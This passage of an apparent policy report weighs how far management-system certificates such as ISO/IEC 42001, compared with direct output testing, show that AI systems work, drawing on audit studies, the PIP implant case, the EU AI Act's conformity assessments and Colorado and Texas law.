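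An average like this can hide big differences between certificate holders. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports Aravind and Christmann's finding that some facilities with ISO 14001 certificates did not differ significantly in environmental performance from facilities without the standard. These certified facilities had put little time or money into maintaining their environmental management systems. The result does not prove that their certificates achieved nothing, but it fits the idea that improvement comes from the work behind a certificate, and that some companies get certified with very little of that work.

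For an insurer, the variation among certified companies matters more than the average effect. If half of them cut their failures by 40% and the other half change nothing, the average cut is 20%, but no company achieves that figure. An insurer with thousands of certified clients could still set prices using the average. One that covers a single large retailer has to find out which half the retailer is in, and it can't use the certificate to do so because companies in both halves hold the same one.

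Surveillance audits should catch some of the companies that let their systems lapse, but these companies held certificates despite being audited. An auditor can't easily tell a company that keeps tidy records of a neglected process from a diligent one. Measuring results would make the difference clear sooner.

### Information security

ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, is the older standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. It also concerns software that changes often and attackers who adapt, but researchers have mostly studied how certification affects a company's finances. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen summarise the mixed results in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*. Two studies, of 32 American companies and of 25 European and American ones, found no gain in share prices after certification. A third, of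 111 announcements, found a positive reaction, and a fourth, of 143 US-listed firms, found higher profitability and labour productivity.

None of these four results shows whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches. Investors may reward a certificate because it wins customers. Among the outcome studies that Özmen and colleagues describe, the one closest to the question compared listed American firms that had breaches with others that had none. It concluded that a certificate might soften the stock market's reaction to a breach, but not that it prevents breaches. Özmen and colleagues also note that a certificate can cover a single local office, so a comparison of breach rates would have to check whether each breach occurred in the certified part of the company.

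The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) comes closer to providing the right data, because it interviews many of the same organisations each year about their security practices and incidents. However, it asks whether they adhere to ISO/IEC 27001, not whether they are certified, so it cannot isolate the effect of the audit. Its results also show how a comparison that ignores size could make the standard appear to increase incidents. Large businesses were more likely than medium-sized ones to follow the standard (24% against 16%), and the largest were also more likely to have an incident other than phishing (74% against 62% of medium-sized businesses).

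Incidents can also lead organisations to improve their controls. Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their basic security controls by the next interview. Of these organisations, 57% reported another harmful incident, compared with 16% of those that had reported no incident the first time. A researcher who looked only at the second interview would therefore find improved controls at some of the organisations most affected by incidents. For ISO/IEC 27001, the evidence doesn't support a figure like the 20% for injuries.

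### Auditors whom the client pays

The companies in all these studies chose and paid their own auditors, as companies do under ISO/IEC 42001. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much this can matter. State law already required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

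The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old arrangement.

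Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements caused most of the effect. Gujarat's auditors also faced weaker checks than accredited certifiers do, so the results do not show that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors hide failures on a similar scale.

The finding is at least as relevant to output testing as to certification, because these auditors were taking measurements, as the retailer's laboratory would. But a measurement is much easier to repeat, and so to check, than an auditor's judgement that a management review was adequate. If the retailer's laboratory reports 1% wrong answers and the true rate is 5%, an insurer who grades 300 fresh answers should find about 15 errors, rather than the 3 expected at the reported rate. The insurer would find 7 or more with a probability of over 99%, whereas a chatbot that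 really had a 1% failure rate would produce that many only about 3% of the time. If the questions came from past conversations and each answer took two minutes to grade, the check would cost around 300 euros.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants in many countries. EU law required it to use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out legally required assessments. In 1997 PIP engaged TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. Under the route PIP used, TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system and later also examined the implants' design file, which specified an approved medical-grade gel.

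PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and prepare records naming the approved gel. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told French police that he had ordered employees to conceal the truth from the auditors. During those ten years TÜV Rheinland did not inspect PIP's business records or have any implants tested.

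French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for 40,000 euros. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had looked at delivery notes and invoices, it would have discovered that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

The German courts referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 (case C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty under the directive then in force to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the purpose of notified bodies' involvement in the procedure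 is to protect the people who use the devices, but it left the conditions for their liability to national law.

That left courts room to disagree. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, while the Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. An insurer trying to recover losses from a certifier should expect similar uncertainty.

Meanwhile, the EU had changed the law with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and to test samples from production or take samples from the market. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, it also required a test of essential materials. Where appropriate, assessors had to check that the quantities a manufacturer bought or made matched the number of finished devices. This check could have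 revealed that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the implants it sold.

Lawmakers responded to the failure of a quality-system audit by keeping the audit and adding tests of the product. This suited the case, because an audit can miss a substitution when all the documents describe the approved material, while a chemical test of an implant does not depend on the documents. Testing could also have failed if PIP had chosen the samples, so the unannounced visits matter as much as the laboratory work.

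This kind of substitution is easier with a chatbot and can happen by accident. A developer might change a setting between testing and release, or the retailer's staff might use a different build from its customers, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code. The equivalent of counting barrels of gel is to compare the version in the test report with the version in the logs of live conversations, which an auditor could do in minutes if the logs record it. If the retailer rents its model, the auditor would also need fresh answers from the live system, because the provider might update the model without announcing it.

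### Incidents at certified companies

In January 2025 Anthropic announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, which would normally still have been valid when the Claude Code problems of spring 2026 got past Anthropic's own tests. The case is evidence about certified systems only if the certificate's scope included Claude Code. If it did, the case shows that a developer with a certificate and a lot of expertise can still release a faulty update. The update reduced quality and did not cause a disaster, but an insurer of the retailer's chatbot would worry about exactly this kind of failure.

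South Korea's national certification scheme, ISMS-P, covers the management of information security and personal data. The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches* reports that the government announced tougher rules in December 2025 in response to data leaks at two certified companies, the telecoms operator SK Telecom and the online retailer Coupang. The same newspaper's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that 27 of the 263 certified companies had experienced breaches of varying size, and that none had lost its certificate as a result.

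Even one breach at a certified company refutes the claim that certification guarantees security, but the 27 breaches do not show whether certification helps, because that depends on how many the same companies would have had without it. About 10% of certified companies had a breach. If the figure for comparable uncertified companies were 15%, certification would look useful, and if it were 5%, it would look useless or harmful. Comparable companies are hard to find, since companies that hold data on millions of people are both more attractive to attackers and more likely to want a certificate.

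Even with a perfect comparison group, 263 companies would be too few. Suppose certification cuts the share of companies with a breach from 10% to 8%, a reduction as large as the one for workplace injuries. A study would need about 3,200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, by the formula for comparing two failure rates. Researchers measuring the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 will face the same problem if they count only serious incidents. They could use far fewer companies if each one measured the failure rate of its AI systems in the same way before and after certification.

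A more direct criticism of the Korean scheme is the absence of revocations. If a company keeps its certificate after a major breach, customers cannot tell from the certificate whether the company has fixed the cause. Under the rules announced in December, a company can lose its certificate after a serious violation such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people. In April 2026 The Asia Business Daily reported further changes to the audits, including more penetration testing, in which assessors try to break into the systems, and live demonstrations of security measures. Certification must also cover critical equipment that attackers could reach from outside. Much like EU device law, the Korean scheme has moved from checking the organisation towards checking what its systems do.

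### How far the results carry over to AI

The injury studies may make AI certification look more effective than it is. When a worker breaks an arm, the employer usually finds out the same day and has to record it. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may never learn that it was wrong, so the retailer has less to learn from and its auditor has fewer records to sample. Factories also change more slowly than chatbots. An improvement that a safety audit prompts in March is probably still in place in December, but a chatbot may have gone through 40 versions by then.

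The effect might also be larger, because safety managers have to change the habits of hundreds of workers, whereas a retailer that finds a mistake in its prompt can correct it for every customer at once. If certification pushes companies that never tested their chatbots into testing them, the first round of fixes could easily cut failures by more than a fifth. The effect probably varies a lot, with the largest gains at companies that did no testing before. Companies that already test well would gain less, and they might also be the most inclined to apply.

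If the 20% carried over exactly, which is a generous assumption, a chatbot's failure rate of 1% would fall to 0.8%, and the retailer's yearly loss would fall from 2.4 million euros to 1.92 million. That worthwhile saving could pay for the audit. But an insurer who doesn't know whether the starting rate is 0.1% or 3% still wouldn't know whether to expect a loss of 192,000 euros or 5.76 million. The premium could therefore vary thirtyfold with the starting rate, while the best estimate is that certification changes it by a fifth.

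## How the EU AI Act combines quality-system assessment with system testing

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires evidence about both the system and the organisation, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must test it against limits set in advance. The provider must also run a quality management system (QMS) to keep its AI systems compliant with the Act. For many high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, only the provider has to check the system and the QMS before release.

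The retailer's refund chatbot is not high-risk. The Act reserves that class for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and for the uses listed in its Annex III. The chatbot must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but the Act does not require the failure rate that the insurer wants. If the retailer also built a tool to filter job applications, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III includes recruitment.

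### Requirements for the system and for the provider

Articles 9 to 15 apply to the system. Article 9 requires the provider to manage the system's risks throughout its life and to test it, at the latest before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For example, the retailer might allow the filter to wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. The retailer has to set this limit before the test, so it can't adjust the limit to fit the result. It still chooses the limit, but an authority could object that a limit of 20%, for instance, does not suit the purpose.

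The Act does not set a number of test runs or a confidence level. If the filter accepts all 50 qualified applicants in a test, the measured rate of wrong rejections is zero, which is below the limit. But the 95% upper bound is 5.8%, and the retailer would need 149 runs without a wrong rejection to bring it below 2%. The term "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9 could reasonably mean that the upper bound, and not only the measured rate, has to stay under the limit, but the wording does not settle this.

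Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. If the retailer had bought the filter instead of building it, its insurer could start with the declared accuracy, although the applicants in the provider's tests might differ from the retailer's.

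The remaining articles cover data quality (10), technical documentation (11), automatic logs (12), information for users (13) and human oversight (14). Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including test logs and all test reports, dated and signed, so a provider that filed only its favourable results would break this rule.

Article 17 applies to the provider's organisation and lists 13 things that its QMS must cover in written policies, procedures and instructions. These include how and how often the provider tests the system before, during and after development, and how it manages modifications, monitors the system in use and reports serious incidents. The retailer could meet Article 17 with excellent procedures for all of this and still fail its own threshold under Article 9 because its filter wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants.

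The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. It lets most small and medium-sized companies meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for microenterprises. It did not change Articles 9 and 15, so a small provider may write shorter procedures but has the same duty to test.

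### Internal control and assessment by a notified body

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. In the first, internal control (Annex VI), providers assess themselves. In the second (Annex VII), an outside notified body examines both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's documentation.

| Step | Annex VI (internal control) | Annex VII (notified body) |
|---|---|---|
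| QMS | The provider verifies that it meets Article 17 | The notified body assesses and approves it |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it | The notified body examines it, with access to training and test data where relevant |
| Tests of the system | The provider's own | The provider's own; the notified body can demand more, and runs its own if they don't satisfy it |
| Changes to the system | The provider judges whether a new assessment is necessary | The notified body assesses any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose |
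| Surveillance | None by an outsider | Periodic audits, in which the notified body may test the system again |

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body first reads the documentation and can ask for more evidence or further tests. It must run tests itself only if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. To get access to the trained model and its parameters, it must give reasons and show that other reasonable means were not enough. If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate. If the training data is unsuitable, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

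An Annex VII certificate is therefore stronger evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it does not guarantee that anyone outside the company ran the system. How much it adds depends on when notified bodies find the company's own tests inadequate. A body that knew the statistics would reject 50 runs without a failure as support for a 2% limit on the failure rate, while one that checked only for a signed test report with a passing result would accept them.

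Annex VII closes one loophole in ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company leave a problematic AI system out of the scope of its certificate. An applicant under Annex VII has to list every AI system that its quality management system covers and supply the technical documentation for each. The notified body also assesses the system that the provider wants to sell.

Surveillance is less strict than the initial assessment. The notified body must carry out periodic audits, but Annex VII does not set their frequency, and additional tests are optional. The annex also does not require the unannounced visits and sample tests that EU medical-device law has required since the PIP implant scandal. A provider whose test reports satisfied the notified body at the start could therefore go through every later audit without an outside test.

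### Which systems take which route

The job filter falls under Annex VI, as does every other use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The retailer could pay for an outside audit of the filter, but the audit would have no legal effect.

A dishonest provider still takes some risk by self-assessing. The retailer must sign a declaration of conformity and keep its documentation for the authorities, who can impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. But an authority is most likely to investigate after a complaint, and a qualified applicant whom the filter rejects will rarely find out why.

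Biometric systems, such as those that identify people on camera, come under point 1 of Annex III. Their providers can choose between Annex VI and Annex VII if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which are European standards made at the Commission's request to support EU law, or common specifications, which the Commission writes itself. Otherwise, they must use Annex VII.

Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has been responsible for these assessments when a biometric system is built on the company's own general-purpose AI model or forms part of a very large online platform. The Commission must have notified bodies do the work on its behalf, and it can dismiss them for poor work. This seems to take the choice of assessor away from the provider, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors, but the provider still pays the notified body directly.

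Section A of the Act's Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, goes through the assessment procedure in that product's own law, with some additions from Annex VII. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but lawmakers are to include those requirements in the product laws.

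The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements for both the system and the QMS to the machinery law, and these must take effect by 2 August 2028. This will probably save machine makers some duplicated work, but the machinery law's own procedures will determine how much outside testing they face.

### The argument for assessing both

Jacobs and colleagues at the German accreditation body DAkkS argue that an assessment has to cover both the system and the organisation that provides it. A system that keeps learning can get worse after an examination, and a "black-box" system may behave in ways the examination did not predict. A single examination of such a system is therefore inconclusive unless someone also examines how the provider handles changes and unexpected behaviour. An assessor can learn only over time whether the provider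 follows its own procedures, so surveillance has to continue while the system is in use. Assessing only the organisation leaves open whether the system meets the requirements.

The argument is strongest for systems that change, because somebody has to decide which updates require a new test. It is weaker for systems that are opaque but unchanging, since testers can still measure their average failure rate. Opacity makes it harder to predict how a system will handle inputs unlike those in the test, and a quality management system does not provide that knowledge but can only make someone more likely to notice the failures.

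Jacobs and colleagues conclude that Annex VII largely meets this standard, but that Annex VI falls short because it involves no third party and only a single assessment of the QMS, without later surveillance. They find a different gap in the product laws, most of which predate the AI Act and draw on a common set of eight procedures, called modules A to H.

A gas boiler might have an AI component that shuts off the gas in an emergency. Under module B, a notified body examines the design. The manufacturer can combine this with module C2, under which an assessor checks finished boilers at random intervals. Neither module includes an audit of the quality management system. These modules work well for a valve, which should be the same on every boiler, but less well for software that may deteriorate because of the data it receives in use.

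Makers of some boats and radio equipment can choose Module H, which relies on an assessment of the manufacturer's quality system. Annex VII of the AI Act resembles H1, a stricter variant that also requires an examination of the design. Jacobs and colleagues found H1 in only two of the product laws, those on lifts and cableways.

An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product has to undergo a third-party assessment. Medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices from such assessment, even dangerous ones. Custom-made software that informs life-or-death diagnoses could therefore be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the high-risk requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Jacobs and colleagues think this is probably unintended and call for an urgent correction. The 2026 regulation added three paragraphs to the article on classification, but none corrects this.

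### Article 43(3) in three versions

Article 43(3) determines which parts of Annex VII apply to AI in Section A products. Its wording has changed, which bears directly on whether an audit can replace a test.

| | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Regulation 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product law's own procedure | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Assessment of the QMS | Only if the product law requires one | Required | Required, with surveillance |
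| Notified body's examination of documents and power to test (points 4.3 to 4.5) | Applies | Deleted | Applies |
| Main gap | System assessed without the QMS, for example under modules B and C | QMS assessed without the system, under module H | Neither, if a notified body carries out the assessment |

The 2024 text left the boiler maker's QMS unexamined. The proposal would have fixed this, but it also deleted the sentence that gave notified bodies the power to examine and test the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that assessing the organisation alone could then be enough where a manufacturer used module H. A boat builder with a well-run quality system could have sold a boat with AI collision avoidance without a required outside test or inspection of the AI.

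Lawmakers did not adopt that version. The text that the European Union published in its Official Journal requires assessment of the QMS and also applies points 3, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and 5 of Annex VII, along with the rule on retraining from point 4.6. The boat builder's notified body therefore has to examine the AI system's documentation, and has to test the system if the builder's own tests are unsatisfactory. The recitals call this a technical correction, which undersells it. (The article by Jacobs and colleagues came out nine days after the date of the regulation, but the journal had accepted it in March, so their criticism concerns the proposal.)

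The new wording does not include point 4.7, under which a notified body assesses each relevant change to a system, so the product law and the Act's general rule about modifications govern changes to AI in products. Point 5 allows new tests during surveillance only for systems with a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". Article 43(3) does not include the passage on issuing that certificate, so a manufacturer could argue that its product has a different certificate and that the power to retest does not apply. The purpose of the amendment counts against this reading.

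The 2026 regulation deliberately preserves the larger exception. Some product laws, such as those for toys and some boats, let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Manufacturers can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

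Before the amendment, it was unclear whether such products were high-risk, since their makers could avoid the third-party assessment on which the classification depends. Jacobs and colleagues argued that they were high-risk, because the condition about AI standards would otherwise be pointless. The recitals of the new regulation say much the same. A toy maker that uses the option therefore still has to test its AI under Article 9, but no notified body has to look at the results.

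The option is of little use because the standards for the system requirements do not exist yet. Once they do, they should make tests more rigorous and easier to compare. They will also allow some toy makers and providers of biometric systems to do without a notified body, so there could be fewer outside checks even as test methods improve.

### EN 18286 and the missing standards for accuracy

The Act's only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286:2026, concerns the organisation and specifies a QMS. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

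Following EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 17(1), which lists what a QMS must cover, and with the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The presumption does not extend to accuracy or robustness. If the retailer follows the standard, authorities will presume that it has proper procedures for testing its job filter, but not that the filter wrongly rejects fewer than 2% of qualified applicants.

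The presumption also comes from following the standard, not from holding a certificate. A commercial certifier could audit the retailer against EN 18286, and a certificate might help persuade an authority or an insurer that the retailer follows the standard. But the audit would not replace the notified body's approval where Annex VII applies, and Annex VI doesn't require such an audit.

EN 18286 gives providers a clearer way to comply with Article 17, and it probably makes QMS assessments more consistent. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything", but also describes it as one of the first building blocks in a larger set.

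The other standards are unfinished. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and quality management as separate items in the Commission's request for standards. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management (prEN 18228) and the first part of a trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229-1) as still under development. The framework's second part covers accuracy and robustness, and the Commission has not cited a standard for either. Compliance is easier to show for cybersecurity, the third subject of Article 15, because the 2026 regulation confirms that AI systems which meet the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

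Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that a draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October. Napolitano argues that once such standards are in place, their interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means. Accuracy raises a similar issue. If a standard prescribed how to measure wrong rejections but let each provider set the limit, an insurer could compare two filters, but the standard would not require either filter to keep wrong rejections low.

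CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows them to skip the formal vote on a draft if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, goes well. They then deal with the comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

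### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not serve this purpose

ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. The standards bodies wrote a new standard instead of using it, probably because it gives organisations much more choice than Article 17 does. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide the scope, the controls and the acceptable risk. Under Article 17, a provider's QMS must cover all the listed subjects and ensure that the provider's high-risk systems comply with the Act.

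The Act also contains duties that there is little reason to include in an international standard, such as reporting serious incidents to an authority, in most cases within 15 days. A harmonised standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements they support. The European Commission's request for standards limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements a standard covers, so the presumption does not extend to requirements missing from the mapping.

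A provider that already controls its documents, runs internal audits and records its tests under ISO/IEC 42001 has done part of the work for Article 17. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that the provider complies with the AI Act, or even with the Act's quality-management requirements.

### When an update requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If the retailer starts using the job filter to decide on promotions, the purpose has clearly changed. It is harder to decide whether an edited prompt counts as a substantial modification.

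Suppose the filter wrongly rejected 1% of qualified applicants before the edit. If the rate rises to 1.5%, the filter is still within its 2% limit, and the retailer can argue that the edit did not affect compliance. If the rate rises to 3%, it exceeds the limit, and the edit was a substantial modification. The retailer can tell these cases apart only by testing, and it would need about 770 applications for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. Even a company with a flawless procedure for classifying updates could classify them wrongly if it ran too few tests.

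Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined beforehand and described in the technical documentation. The definition of a substantial modification suggests that other planned updates can qualify too. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant.

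The retailer might plan to retrain the filter every month and release the new version only if it wrongly rejects at most 12 of 1,000 qualified applicants. With 12 wrongful rejections, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be just under 2%. A version with a true rate of 1% would pass about four times in five, so the retailer would sometimes have to keep the old version for another month. An assessor could approve this rule once, and auditors could later check whether the retailer followed it. This is probably the best use of a QMS assessment for a system that changes often, because a numerical limit gives the auditor much more to check than a promise to "test appropriately".

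The arrangement is weaker if a supplier changes the underlying model without notice. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about relevant changes that it intends to make or becomes aware of, so a provider that does not watch for unannounced updates may miss a change and not report it. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier of a model or component promises the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The retailer could use that agreement to require notice of updates.

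If the retailer sold its filter to a hotel chain that then substantially modified it, the chain would become the provider and have to carry out its own assessment. The 2026 regulation requires the original provider to cooperate by disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and by giving technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but the retailer could not use this exemption because its filter is already high-risk.

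### When the rules apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as the job filter, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Notified bodies that already assess Section A products may assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

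Some products may face fewer or lighter requirements under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give at least equal protection, so that particular duties under the Act, including those in Articles 9, 15 and 17, need not apply in full. The regulation forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection. It will be difficult to judge whether a product law's testing rules are equivalent for AI, since most of those laws were written for products without AI.

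The requirements also don't apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. If the retailer puts its filter into service in November 2027, this exemption gives it a reason to describe later updates as minor, or to keep an old version running when a better one is available. An insurer can't assume that every recruitment system in use in 2028 has been assessed under the Act, because many may not have been.

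## How United States law and regulators use frameworks and tests

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, so the legal value of a certificate or a test depends on the state and the industry. Texas law gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing. Colorado passed a law that gave weight to ISO/IEC 42001, then repealed it before it took effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, approves some updates to AI software in advance, on condition that each update passes a specified test. State insurance supervisors can ask insurers for both governance records and test results, but the insurers choose their own pass marks.

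### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act relied partly on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework recommends testing systems before release and regularly in use. It sets no maximum failure rate, and NIST does not certify companies against it.

The Act required companies that used high-risk AI to run a risk-management programme, and it listed this framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the criteria for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company also had a defence against the state's attorney general if it had found and cured its violation, for example through adversarial testing (tests that try to make a system fail) or an internal review, and otherwise complied with the two documents or a comparable framework.

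The defence therefore did not require a certificate. A certificate would have been useful evidence of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, but a certified company that had not found and fixed its violation had no defence.

No company could ever use the defence, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the Act took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers "automated decision making technology" that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. Another law firm summary, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the defences among the provisions removed. Following the NIST framework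 or ISO/IEC 42001 is no longer a statutory defence in Colorado, as the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) points out.

Colorado's rewritten AI law instead requires companies to give consumers disclosures, explanations after an adverse outcome, a chance to correct data, and meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Many industries are exempt, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

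Shook, Hardy & Bacon consider the loss of the defences less significant than it appears. That seems right, because most of the duties to which the defences applied have gone too. The remaining duties mostly concern individual decisions. If a tool covered by the law wrongly turns down 2% of qualified people, and one of them asks for an explanation and a human review, the company can't respond with just a certificate or proof that the tool is right 98% of the time.

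Either could still serve as ordinary evidence in a lawsuit under the anti-discrimination laws, which the new law leaves in place. The court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

### What Texas protects

The Texas law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a defendant is not liable if someone else misused its AI system, or if the defendant discovers a violation through one of the following:

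- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile (a supplement to its framework) or another recognised risk-management framework for AI.

The framework matters only for the internal review. The wording of the statute doesn't support substantial compliance as a defence in its own right, although Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law firm's guide to the Act, presents it as one. A company that followed the NIST profile carefully but never noticed its violation would probably have no defence under this clause.

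Suppose a recruitment manager at the retailer secretly has someone set the job filter to reject applicants over 50, which would be intentional age discrimination. The retailer's testers submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in age, and the filter rejects the older applicant in 480 of them. The retailer can rely on this discovery without following any framework. If a compliance officer instead finds the manager's instruction while reviewing emails, the retailer must also show substantial compliance with a framework. In both cases, the attorney general could object that the retailer already knew, because its own manager gave the instruction.

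The statute does not mention certificates, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help show substantial compliance. The attorney general could still dispute whether a management-system standard is a "risk management framework", or whether the certificate covered the job filter. The first objection looks weak, because Colorado's 2024 Act treated the standard as such a framework, but no Texas provision settles the question.

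The clause also doesn't define testing, so a ten-question test might qualify as readily as one with 3,000 questions. It doesn't require the defendant to cure the violation it found, which Colorado's defence did require, or to find it before the attorney general does. Read literally, the clause protects a company that discovers a violation and continues it, though a court may well resist that reading.

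A clean test gives the retailer no protection under this clause, because the retailer has not discovered a violation. It could only use the result to argue that no violation happened. Keeping records of failed tests from before release is fairly safe, since the attorney general cannot seek penalties for a system that nobody has deployed.

The defence covers only violations of this law, and most of its prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. A difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself show intentional discrimination, although federal employment law may still apply to it. A wrong refund answer violates none of the prohibitions, so the defence does not help the retailer's insurer.

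Before suing, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure the violation. The company has to supply documents showing how it did so and change its internal policies as needed to prevent another violation. New test results would help show that the violation was cured, and management-system records would help show the policy changes. Penalties run from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

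After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can also demand "any metrics the person uses" to evaluate the system's performance. The law does not require companies to measure performance, so a company that doesn't has no metrics to provide.

| | Colorado, 2024 Act | Colorado, 2026 law | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | From 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Since 1 January 2026 |
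| Following a framework | Half of a defence | No defence | A condition for relying on an internal review |
| Finding a violation by testing | A defence only with a cure and a framework | No defence | A defence without a framework |
| Certificate necessary | No | No | No |

### Approving a medical-device update in advance

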